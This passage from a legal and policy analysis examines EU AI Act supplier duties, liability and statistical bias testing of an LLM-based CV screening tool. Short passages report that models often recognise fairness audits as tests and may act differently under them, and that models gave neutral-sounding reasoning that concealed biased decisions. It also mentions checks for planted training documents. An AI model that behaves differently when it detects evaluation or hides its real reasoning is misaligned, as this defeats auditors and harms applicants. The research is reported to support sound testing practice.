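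For recruitment tools, both rules apply from 2 December 2027, the same day as Article 10. But a company that launches a CV tool that month must finish its conformity assessment before the launch, so it needs information from its suppliers in the summer or autumn of 2027, before Article 25 obliges them to provide it.

### Taking over someone else's system

Suppose an employer tells its HR staff to rank applicants with a general chat assistant, and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The assistant's seller is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but Article 25(2) requires it to cooperate closely with the employer. It must give the information, technical access and other help that the employer needs for its new duties, particularly for the conformity assessment. The amended text, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists three things that this includes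 where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's obligations
- known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The first item is demanding because a provider's obligations include meeting the data requirements of Article 10. A seller whose assistant was never high-risk may have no document that covers those requirements. The phrase "making available" suggests that the seller must hand over what it has, not write a new file for each customer. If so, the list of known limitations may be the most useful thing the employer receives.

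The seller owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one.

### Written agreements with suppliers

The software company with the CV tool hasn't taken over anyone's system, so it relies on Article 25(4). That provision requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and each third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must specify, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art, the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to "fully comply" with the Act.

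The duty to reach an agreement falls on both parties. If the model provider won't negotiate with a thirty-person company that makes a high-risk system, that company has no agreement and is arguably in breach as well.

Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence don't need an agreement, but this exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models. The developer of an open general-purpose model therefore has to make agreements with the makers of high-risk systems, even if Article 53 exempts it from giving them any documentation. This seems hard to put into practice, because a company can download a model by accepting its licence without ever contacting the developer, who then may not know that an agreement is needed.

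### What the Omnibus changed

MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported during the negotiations that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The final text does the second of these things and only partly the first:

| Provision | Original Act | After the Omnibus |
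|---|---|---|
| Article 25(2): who must cooperate | The first provider of the AI system | The same |
| Article 25(2): what it must give | Necessary information, technical access and other help | The same, with the three listed items |
| Article 25(4): which suppliers need an agreement | Suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components or processes | Suppliers of AI models as well |
| Article 99(4): specific fines | Neither paragraph on the list | Both paragraphs on the list |

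Article 25(2) still doesn't impose duties on a company in its role as a model provider. If one company makes the model and another sells the assistant, the employer can invoke it only against the assistant's seller.

Article 25(4) binds model providers and now names AI models. It arguably covered them before, since a model is a component. The open-source exemption also excludes general-purpose models, which would have been unnecessary if the paragraph didn't cover them. Schnurr read "components" as including models before lawmakers formally adopted the Omnibus. The amendment therefore adds little to providers' duties and mainly removes a possible excuse for not complying.

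The fines are a bigger change. A breach of either paragraph can now cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure is the limit for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a model provider with a turnover of €20 billion and €60,000 for a software company with a turnover of €2 million.

However, the new fine may not apply to every supplier. It covers the obligations of "providers and operators", and Osborne Clarke's consolidated text defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. The firm that sells the fine-tuned hiring model supplies an AI model, so it needs a written agreement with its customers. But if its fine-tuning is too minor to make it a model provider, it seems to fit none of these roles, and an authority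 might have no power to fine it.

It is also unclear who would fine a large model provider. The AI Office enforces the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, but Article 25 is not in that chapter, so national authorities would presumably impose the fines. The recitals on the amendments to the Act don't explain the changes to Article 25.

### Asking for the age profile of the training data

Suppose the software company asks its model provider for the age profile of the pre-training data, because it worries that the model has learned little about older workers.

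If the company buys access directly from the model provider, the provider has to deal with the request but doesn't have to grant every one. Schnurr argues that a supplier owes only what is necessary for a specific obligation under the Act and supported by the state of the art. If Article 10 covers only data that the software company controls, the company would have to base its request on another duty, such as documenting the tool's accuracy for particular groups.

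Schnurr also suggests that the more an input affects a system's risks, the more the system's maker should be able to ask of the supplier. This would favour the software company, since the model produces every score. A calendar service that the tool uses to schedule interviews would owe far less.

The request still fails, because the model provider almost certainly doesn't know the answer. Web pages rarely state their author's age, and there is no accepted method for guessing it from clues in billions of documents. The provider could therefore decline by citing the state of the art, without mentioning trade secrets.

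A supplier's lack of information shouldn't always excuse it from providing any. Schnurr's list of data information for Article 10 includes quality metrics and bias results only "where available", which would reward a supplier for never measuring them. Elsewhere, Schnurr sets a higher minimum, requiring the supplier to provide all information relevant to compliance that the maker can't reasonably obtain itself. A sensible compromise would be to require suppliers to run tests that are standard in the industry, but not to invent new measurements.

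The software company would do better to ask narrower questions. No authority has ruled on such requests, but the wording of Article 25(4) suggests the following answers:

| Request | Can the model provider refuse? |
|---|---|
| Age profile of the pre-training data | Yes, because no accepted method exists |
| Approximate share of German text | Perhaps the exact figure, but hardly a rough one |
| Results of any tests for age bias | Probably not, though it can insist on confidentiality |
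| A copy of the pre-training data | Yes, as a trade secret |
| Advance notice of a new model version | It has no obvious reason to |

The Act is badly drafted on whether a model provider can refuse to share information on grounds of trade secrecy. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets and confidential business information, but only under paragraphs 2 and 3. Paragraph 3 determines who counts as the provider when an AI system is a safety component of a product, and it doesn't require anyone to share information. Lawmakers probably meant paragraph 4, but the Omnibus left the reference unchanged.

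This duty probably won't force anyone to reveal trade secrets, because Recital 88 says suppliers should not have to compromise them. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't cancel a duty. The model provider could refuse to show its data, but it would have difficulty withholding all useful information, because the agreement must enable the software company to comply. An obvious middle ground would be to share test results under a non-disclosure agreement.

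### When a cloud platform stands in between

Many companies access a model through a cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, that hosts other developers' models. If the software company does this, its contract is with the platform, which may know as little about the training data as the company does.

Article 25(4) doesn't make clear whether the developer or the platform has to answer. The developer made the model, but the platform supplies it to the software company along with the service. Schnurr compares two ways of organising the flow of information. In a bilateral arrangement, which the wording of Article 25(4) suggests, every supplier deals directly with the maker of the high-risk system. In a chain, the software company would ask the platform, and the platform would ask the developer.

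Schnurr recommends a chain of agreements because companies can't make agreements with suppliers they can't identify. A chain would also require far fewer agreements. Suppose an agent product combines inputs from nine suppliers, and 1,000 companies build high-risk systems on it. With bilateral agreements, each company would need one with the agent's seller and nine with the seller's suppliers, or 10,000 in total. A chain would need 1,009, with 1,000 between the companies and the seller and nine between the seller and its suppliers.

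But the chain depends on each contract in it. Article 25(4) covers what suppliers owe the maker but, as Schnurr acknowledges, largely leaves out what they owe each other. The platform could truthfully reply that it asked the developer and got no answer. If an answer has to pass through three companies, and each passes on something usable 80% of the time, the software company gets a usable answer only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

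It would therefore be better to keep the chain as the normal route and let the maker go directly to the model's developer if the chain fails. The developer is usually easy to identify. For general-purpose models, the software company already has a limited right of this kind under Article 53. That right doesn't depend on a contract, but it covers little about the data.

### Confidential answers and warnings

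Schnurr would have suppliers share information in different ways depending on how sensitive it is. A supplier would publish general facts about its product, such as its purpose and main functions, and give test procedures and performance figures to individual customers in confidence. It could show the most sensitive material, such as details of where the data came from, to an authority or a trusted third party.

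A trusted third party might suit the CV tool well. An auditor could check that the model provider's bias tests included applicants over 55 and met an agreed threshold, without showing the software company the test set. Article 25(4) doesn't provide for this, but the parties could write it into their contract. Sending the information to an authority instead would be harder, because the supplier owes it to the maker. The software company would also have to sign a declaration that its tool complies without having seen part of the evidence.

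The agreement should also cover information that the software company wouldn't know to ask for. Schnurr distinguishes "pull", where the maker asks, from "push", where the supplier reports without a request. The supplier needs to push information about updates, newly discovered weaknesses, and serious incidents in other companies' products that use the same model. With such a clause, the model provider would tell the software company if a competitor's tool had treated older applicants unfairly. The Act's rules on incident reporting don't guarantee this.

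### Model contract terms

A small company can't negotiate all this with a large supplier. Article 25(4) therefore allows the AI Office to develop voluntary model terms, which it must publish free of charge. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published either the model terms or the value-chain guidelines that would be their natural basis.

The Omnibus didn't update this part of the paragraph, which still describes model contract terms for suppliers of "tools, services, components or processes", although the duty itself now names AI models. The AI Office could presumably treat an AI model as a component, and it should, because small companies need the most help when contracting with model providers. The terms would still be voluntary. They would mainly help the software company as a benchmark, since a model provider that offered far less would have to explain why.

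### Suppliers that rule out high-risk use

The seller of a general assistant benefits in two ways if its materials consistently exclude high-risk uses. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the product stays out of the high-risk class, and under Article 25(2), the seller owes no help to a customer that uses it for recruitment anyway. The seller gives up very little, since it can still sell the same assistant to the same employers for everything else. An employer that ignores the exclusion has all the duties of a provider but no right to information about the system.

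Article 25(4) has no such exception. Taken literally, it requires a model provider whose terms prohibit recruitment tools to make an agreement with a company that builds one anyway. Schnurr considers this excessive and would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the maker concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could then rule out high-risk use in their terms, unless their marketing or other circumstances showed that they knew of the use and had accepted it.

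Schnurr's condition would release nearly all developers of open-source general-purpose models from the duty, because almost nobody who downloads such a model has a contract with its developer about a particular product. This goes against the plain wording of the Act's open-source exemption, which deliberately keeps general-purpose models within the duty.

It would also be hard to prove what a supplier knew. A model provider might receive 50,000 requests a day from one customer that all begin "score this application from 1 to 10". A provider that monitors traffic for other breaches of its terms could easily notice, but one that has promised not to read its customers' data could honestly say it knew nothing. A rule based on knowledge therefore gives suppliers a reason not to monitor how their models are used. A fairer test would be whether the supplier enforces its ban with the same tools it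 uses against spam or fraud.

A supplier can still legitimately exclude recruitment if it intends the exclusion to be followed. A company that has never tested its model on CVs protects applicants by keeping it out of hiring. The problem is suppliers that formally prohibit a use but still take revenue from it.

### The suppliers' objections

Suppliers have good reasons to dislike an open-ended duty. They don't know in advance what a customer may demand, and Schnurr warns that some might refuse to supply makers of high-risk products at all. This would do the most harm in fields such as medicine, where AI could bring large benefits. Some information is also dangerous to share widely, since a list of a model's weaknesses helps attackers as well as customers.

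The number of requests is also a problem. Suppose 10,000 makers of high-risk systems each send a model provider 20 questions, and each answer takes two hours. Answering them all would take 400,000 hours, or the annual work of more than 230 people. Trivial questions would also delay urgent ones. Schnurr wants guidelines to clarify which requests a supplier may decline and when it may ask a customer to justify a request.

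But most of those questions would be the same for every customer. If 18 of the 20 are standard, the model provider can answer them once, in 36 hours. Answering the other two for each customer would take 40,000 hours, or a year's work for about 23 people, which a company that serves 10,000 businesses can afford. The objection therefore supports standard answers rather than a narrow duty.

Schnurr is more convincing about the search engines and map services that an agent consults while it runs. If every operator of such a service needed written agreements, rules for high-risk AI would spread to much of the internet. Model providers are in a different position, because they sell their models for companies to build on. CERRE members such as Microsoft would also benefit from a rule that suits map services.

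### Product liability

A ban in the terms of use protects a supplier less when an injured person sues. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. The Directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and its recitals describe the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

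A component's manufacturer is also liable if a defect in the component makes the whole product defective. A model inside a finished tool would probably count as a component, even if the tool reaches it through an API. Suppose a hospital uses a system that scores surgical risk, and a flaw in the underlying model makes the system underestimate the risk for patients over 80. One of these patients is injured in an operation that a correct score would have ruled out. If a court awards €100,000, the patient can collect the full amount from either the system's maker or the model provider, and the two companies then divide the cost.

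The model provider can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the maker's instructions. This gives the provider a reason to answer the maker's questions. If it had warned the maker that it had never tested the model on patients over 80, it could argue that the maker should have designed the system around that gap. That argument would be much weaker if the provider had ignored a question about this.

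Companies can't use a contract to limit their liability to an injured person. A court judges a product's safety partly by its reasonably foreseeable use, so banning medical use wouldn't automatically protect a model provider that could foresee hospitals adopting its model. A micro or small company that makes a software component can, however, agree with the product's manufacturer that the manufacturer won't reclaim compensation from it. The firm with the hiring model might ask for such a clause.

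An injured person may also be able to obtain more information about training data than the software company can. If the claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, which could include Article 10.

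The Directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its product remains liable for the product, so the maker of a tool based on a non-commercial open model may have nobody to share the cost with.

The Directive offers much less for the CV tool. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Its recitals state that financial loss or discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim. A 58-year-old whom the tool wrongly rejects for forty jobs could claim only if the rejections caused a medically recognised psychological illness, and would struggle to prove that the tool was responsible. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made fault easier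 to prove in other kinds of cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The applicant can still sue the employer for age discrimination under national law. To defend itself, the employer would need the software company's test results for older applicants, and the software company might need to show what its model provider had told it about age bias.

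## Testing the finished system when the training data cannot be inspected

The software company can't prove that the pre-training data suit its CV tool, but it can show how the tool treats applicants. It can run the tool on applications like those it will process in use, count the mistakes and compare them across groups. Article 10 requires suitable testing data in any case. How well such tests can substitute for inspecting the training data depends on how many people they include and how closely they resemble real use.

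### Building the test set

The company bases its test data on the purpose stated in its instructions. It needs German and Austrian adverts for office jobs and applications for those jobs, including badly formatted ones. It must keep this data separate from the applications it used to tune its prompts.

The company also has to define the outcome. The tool produces scores, but applicants care about whether a recruiter reads their CV. If customers usually read the top 30% of the list, the company can count those applicants as shortlisted.

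The test set also needs correct answers. Old hiring decisions are a poor source because they may contain the recruiters' prejudices. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) instead built 210 CVs for 14 jobs, each with a known pattern of required and preferred qualifications, and 15 experts reviewed the job descriptions and the intended order of the candidates. If a tool ranks a CV without a required qualification above a complete one, it has made a mistake, whatever recruiters decided in the past. The four language models they tested generally told qualification levels apart better when asked for a score than for a simple pass or fail, which supports the CV tool's design.

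Constructed CVs are tidier than real ones, so the company should use both. Two or three recruiters could rate each real applicant without seeing the tool's score.

### Shortlisting rates and errors by group

Suppose the test set has 1,000 applicants over 55 and 1,000 younger ones, and the recruiters consider 400 in each group qualified:

| Shortlisted by the tool | Younger applicants | Applicants over 55 |
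|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |
| Qualified applicants | 240 of 400 (60%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |
| Unqualified applicants | 60 of 600 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports three measures that the company could calculate from such a table. The impact ratio divides one group's shortlisting rate by the other's, which gives 24/30, or 0.8. The parity difference is the gap between the two rates, which is 6 percentage points. The equal-opportunity difference is the same gap among qualified people only, which is 15 points.

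In the United States, a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant. The ratio in the example is exactly at this "four-fifths" threshold, yet a qualified older applicant is a quarter less likely to reach a recruiter than a qualified younger one. Article 10 sets no such threshold, so the company has to choose and defend its own.

### How many applicants a test needs

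Even a fair tool will shortlist slightly different shares of two groups by chance. A test therefore needs enough people to make a real difference stand out. Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). Zarathu's *2 sided equality*, an online calculator, gives the standard formula. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

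n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shortlisting rates, z₁ is 1.96 for 5% significance and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. For a fall from 30% to 24%:

n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1824) / 0.06² ≈ 855

If 2% of applicants are over 55, as in the graduate scheme, the company would have to collect about 43,000 applications to find 855 of them. It can manage with fewer if it compares the older applicants with all the younger ones instead of an equal number. The formula then divides p₁(1 − p₁) by the number of younger applicants per older one:

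| Share of applicants over 55 | Older applicants needed | Applications needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (graduate scheme) | 407 | about 20,000 |
| 4% (the company's own CVs) | 417 | about 10,400 |
| 30% (bus company) | 594 | about 2,000 |

The company's 10,000 CVs would therefore almost suffice if it used every one for testing and none for fine-tuning.

Detecting smaller gaps takes far more people. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, a table from a Cambridge research unit, gives 295 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20%. Detecting a fall to 27% takes about 3,550 per group. Audits commonly set much lower minimums. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), for example, calculates selection rates for any group with at least 100 records. With 100 people per group, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to about 14%, but will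 usually miss a fall to 24%.

Comparing qualified people is more efficient in the example above. Detecting a fall from 60% to 45% takes about 170 qualified people per group, or 425 applicants per group if 40% are qualified. This saving requires recruiters to rate every applicant, which is expensive.

Matched pairs require an even smaller sample. The company copies each CV, changes only the signs of age and compares the two results. Suppose the tool shortlists only the younger version in 8% of pairs and only the older version in 2%. The gap is again 6 points, but about 220 pairs are enough to detect it because each CV is compared with its own altered copy. The method is easier for gender than for age. Changing a first name leaves the applicant's qualifications intact, but older applicants normally have longer careers, and a CV with an older applicant and a short career looks strange. Matched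 pairs also can't show how the tool handles the careers that older people really have.

### Recording the gaps

In the record of data gaps that Article 10(2)(h) requires, it is most useful to state what the test could have missed. Suppose the company has gathered 2,000 younger applicants and 680 older ones:

| Group or condition | In the test set | Smallest fall from 30% it would reliably detect | Next step |
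|---|---|---|---|
| Over 55, Germany | 600 | To about 24% | None for now |
| Over 55, Austria | 80 | To about 18% | Collect more Austrian applications |
| Applicants with a disability | Unknown | Cannot say | Test matched pairs with invented CVs |
| CVs written with a chatbot | Unknown | Cannot say | Label a sample |

The Austrian row shows the kind of gap that an overall figure for older applicants would hide. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found the same problem in real decisions. They obtained about 4 million applications to 1,746 positions from pymetrics, a company whose software judged applicants by how they played online games. Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. But when they tested positions separately, 10.6%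 of the positions they could analyse failed for Black applicants, even after correcting for the number of tests.

Testing each position separately leaves small samples, however. A position received 2,404 applications on average, so a group that makes up 2% of applicants would have about 48 members. Many positions may have passed only because they had too few applicants for the test to detect a difference between groups. About 60% of applicants had also not stated their race. The company therefore needs pooled results for precision and separate results for countries and types of job, with the uncertainty stated for each.

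### What audits of language models have found

In the best-known audits, researchers vary the names on CVs. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs from 0 to 100. The CVs had randomly assigned qualifications and names that signalled gender and race. The researchers' summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models favoured women and most penalised Black men. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower.

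These small gaps can affect who advances because many scores lie close to any cutoff. If an employer advanced everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of applicants, a Black man's chance of advancing would fall by 1.4 percentage points. By the formula above, a company would need about 18,000 people per group to detect that difference, which is why such studies use invented CVs.

*Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) proposes treating a bias as smaller when detecting it takes a larger sample. This is a sensible way for one company to set priorities, but it understates the effect of a model that many companies use, because a difference of 1.4 percentage points among a million applicants amounts to 14,000 people.

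Newer models seem to differ. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, asking each for yes-or-no decisions on 24,024 pairs of candidates whose profiles were identical except for the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose white-sounding names 2.12 points more often than Black-sounding ones. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no clear gap or one in favour of Black-sounding names, up to 3.01 points. Among OpenAI's newer models, GPT-4o mini favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points and GPT-5.4 mini by 0.14 points, though the latter gap could be chance.

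GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points in this audit, but women in the one by An and colleagues. The two audits used different CVs and instructions and asked for different kinds of answer, so we can't tell which difference was responsible. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) show in *Before a Human Reads the Name* how much the kind of answer can matter. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, with different names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words, and gave them to five models playing two kinds of recruiter. In all ten combinations of model and recruiter, the models estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%, but the lists of recommended jobs showed only a slight gender tilt. Salary estimates are therefore weak evidence for or against bias in a tool that ranks applicants.

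Some recent audits have found little evidence of bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. They say they can't exclude smaller effects, but for hiring they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one an earlier study of charitable aid had found. Roy and colleagues also found little or no bias by name, including for Indian surnames associated with caste.

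The format of a test can also make a model look biased when it isn't. *Beyond the Name* (2026) compared 41,717 pairs of CVs and found a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 when a model had to pick one of two candidates. This result came from the format and the order of the candidates, not from bias. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o mini chose the candidate in its preferred position in 92.8% of comparisons between a man and a woman. The CV tool avoids this problem because it scores one applicant at a time.

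These audits don't establish how the tool treats a 58-year-old bookkeeper in Graz, because they vary gender and race, mostly with names common in the United States. Yet a review of field experiments that Keita and colleagues cite found that employers discriminate against older candidates at least as severely as against ethnic minorities. The software company can use these audits' methods, but it has to produce its own results.

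### Sensitive data under Article 4a

To compare shortlisting rates for applicants with and without a disability, the company has to know who has one, but data protection law generally bars companies from processing health data. The ordinary data protection rules apply to gender and age.

Article 4a makes an exception for bias checks. It was originally open only to providers of high-risk systems, but the Omnibus extended it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According to the recitals, deployers can cause bias too, and bias can also arise in systems that are not high-risk, such as tools that score applications for public permits. The exception is also meant to apply before the high-risk rules do, so that providers can prepare.

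A company may use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias only under narrow conditions. It must show that bias detection can't work with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must secure the sensitive data, restrict and document access to them, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It must also keep other parties from receiving or accessing them.

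These conditions give the company a reason to test with invented CVs. If pairs of CVs that differ only in the mention of a disability show how the tool reacts to it, it is hard to argue that processing real applicants' health data is strictly necessary. Real data become necessary for testing what the pairs can't show, such as whether the tool handles the actual careers of disabled people badly.

An employer may know which applicants have a disability, but the ban on access by others apparently prevents it from giving this information to the software company for testing. The extension to deployers is therefore valuable, because the employer can now run the comparison itself and report only the totals. However, few employers will have enough disabled applicants to learn much from it. The software company has a similar problem with its model provider. It can keep a list of applicants' disabilities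 on its own servers and match it with the scores afterwards, but if a CV mentions a disability, whoever runs the model can see it.

### Rare cases and missing conditions

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that a group of a few people may provide no conclusive evidence of bias, however large the disparity. If the tool rejects 70% of all applicants, it would reject all five members of a small group 17% of the time by chance (0.7⁵). The group would need at least nine members for a complete rejection to be rare enough (0.7⁹, or 4%) to meet the usual 5% standard.

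*Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) notes that New York City's audit rule for hiring tools lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Article 10 has no such cutoff, so the company can't ignore a small group. It can, however, record that it doesn't know how the tool treats that group.

A test can also be large enough but leave out the conditions that cause the problem. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks gave models CVs along with instructions not to discriminate. The models showed little bias in simple tests. Adding a company's name, its location, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. In their written reasoning, the models gave neutral-sounding justifications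 that didn't reveal the bias.

The wording of the job advert can also affect scores. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models gave women lower recommendation scores when the advert used assertive, stereotypically masculine language. Every customer of the CV tool writes its own adverts, so the company should test the tool with a wide sample of them. Removing names from CVs wouldn't solve the problem. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined CVs that language models had written from anonymised German job profiles and found wording associated with gender in every model family.

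Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what an obvious audit was for, 89% of the answers identified it as a fairness or bias test, compared with 2% when they mixed the demographic contrast into a list of candidates of varying quality. The company should therefore hide its matched pairs among ordinary applications and never present both versions of a pair together.

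### Public benchmarks and model updates

Public benchmarks don't match any particular purpose, though they are free and let a company compare itself with others. The hiring part of the benchmark that Vohra and Ravikiran used has 12 basic profiles. *FAIRE* (2025) covers race and gender in fields from finance to agriculture, so it would provide little evidence about Austrian office workers over 55. A good result on either doesn't show that the company's testing data are representative in view of the intended purpose. A bad result is more useful, since it gives the company a reason to choose a different model or test more closely.

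A test result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. OpenAI's models changed enough between 2023 and 2026 to reverse a gap, so old results are weak evidence about a successor, whether or not replacing the model legally counts as a substantial modification. Much smaller changes can matter near the pass mark. *Same Model, Different People* reports fairness tests that researchers repeated after changing only the numerical settings under which a computer runs the model. Of the 17 verdicts whose margin of error included the pass mark, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did. Most of the changed verdicts came from small models that work on tables of data, but they are still a reason to treat a narrow pass by the CV tool as undecided.

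The company can easily rerun a test once it has the applications. However, each time it adjusts its prompts in response to a result, the test set becomes a little more like tuning data, and the company needs new applications to get an independent result. If it used health data under Article 4a and has since deleted them, it also has to collect those data again.

### Whether testing outputs is enough

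There is a strong case that testing a tool's outputs measures its quality better than inspecting its training data. A rejected applicant suffers from what the tool does, whatever its training text looked like. The data can also be a poor predictor of the tool's behavior, as the experiments with toxic text and skewed images showed. A test covers the combined effect of the pre-training data, the provider's fine-tuning and the company's own prompts, and doesn't need the provider's cooperation.

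The main objection to testing the finished system is that a test can reveal a flaw without showing what caused it or how to fix it. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. They suspected that the cause was the training developers add after pre-training, partly to correct bias, but could not confirm this. The software company would be in a similar position if it found that its tool shortlisted 24% of older applicants and 30% of younger ones. The cause could be web text in the training data, the provider's fine-tuning, a prompt that asks for "recent" experience, or software that misreads older CV layouts.

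The company can investigate some of these flaws by changing one thing at a time. Keita and colleagues did this with 300 CVs and found that, where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest. This kind of experiment can identify which part of a CV or prompt triggers a flaw, which may be enough for the company to fix it, but it can't identify which training data caused it.

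Bias can sometimes be reduced without tracing it to its source. Karvonen and Marks found the patterns of activity inside the models that correspond to race and gender, and neutralised them while the models were running. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. The method requires access to the model's internals, which the software company doesn't have through an API. With an open model, the company could try the same for age, but it would have to check that the change didn't damage the tool's judgement of experience.

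So the objection is more about access than testing. A company with access to the model's internals may be able to repair it without seeing the training data. A company with only API access can change its prompts, fine-tune the model if the provider allows it, or switch models, and then test again.

Buscemi and colleagues describe documentation and testing as "complementary rather than hierarchical". For the CV tool, testing deserves more weight wherever the company can find enough applicants, because it measures what the law is meant to protect. Information about the training data is most useful where tests are weakest, and for a group of five applicants it may be the only evidence. A low share of German text would show the company where to look first, and a check for planted documents covers faults that no ordinary test set would trigger.

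## Data quality rules that do not depend on a purpose

A software company that finds a bias against older applicants can change its prompts or switch models, but the AI Act does not require the model provider to have used better training data. During the negotiations on the Act, the member states and Parliament each drafted a rule that would have imposed such a duty, and China has adopted one. In each case, lawmakers needed a way to judge the data without relying on a stated use.

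### The Council's plan of 2022

The member states' draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), kept the data requirements of Article 10, but for general-purpose AI systems covered by its Article 4b, it changed "intended purpose" to mean possible high-risk use. These were systems that customers might use as high-risk systems or as parts of them, including pre-trained models sold on their own. The provider of the model behind the CV tool would have had to judge its data against every use in Annex III.

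No developer could literally pass that test, as with the office assistants discussed earlier, and the ministers seem to have realised this. They left the Commission to adapt the requirements through implementing acts within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, taking account of technical feasibility. Given when the Act entered into force, that deadline would have been 1 February 2026. The Commission missed its 2 February deadline for the classification guidelines, so it might well have missed this one too.

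One merit of leaving the details to the Commission was that it could decide which jobs and countries the data must cover, even though developers can't know which ones their customers will choose. For example, it could have required a minimum amount of text about manual jobs in every official EU language. That would have been a political choice, but developers could have met the requirement before they started training.

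Under Article 4c, a provider could avoid all this by explicitly excluding every high-risk use. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it didn't count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that customers might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse also had to take proportionate steps to stop it. This was stricter than the Commission's current draft guidelines, under which a clear and consistent written exclusion is enough. If a model provider had noticed a customer using its model to score thousands of CVs, it could not have relied on its terms of use alone.

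The member states' ambassadors backed the draft unanimously, and the ministers adopted it on 6 December 2022. BusinessEurope, a federation of national business associations, objected that regulating general-purpose systems so broadly "defies the logic of the risk-based approach".

### The case for regulating uses

Hacker, Engel and Mauer raised a similar objection in a 2023 paper on large generative models. They argued that rules must fit the particular nature of pre-trained models, so the law should focus on concrete high-risk applications rather than on the model itself. This makes sense for representativeness, because only the maker of the CV tool can say whom its data should represent.

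"Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models" still proposes minimum standards for all large generative models, high-risk duties for high-risk uses, and cooperation along the value chain. It also suggests that non-discrimination rules might apply to the developers themselves. Someone could therefore accept its main argument and still want model providers to check their data for bias.

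Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, allocates duties partly by who controls a risk and who can foresee it. Developers control the selection of training data and can foresee some general risks, such as toxic output, so control and foreseeability both support a duty to address those risks. Only control supports a duty to make the data representative, because the developer controls the pre-training data completely but can't foresee whether a customer will rank bookkeepers in Graz or bus drivers in Hamburg. This lack of foresight is the strongest reason to regulate uses, but it doesn't apply to planted documents, which a developer can look for regardless of how customers use the model.

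### Parliament's Article 28b

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. According to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*, 499 members voted in favour and 28 against, with 93 abstentions. Its new Article 28b regulated "foundation models" even before anyone built them into a product. This was then the common term for what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models.

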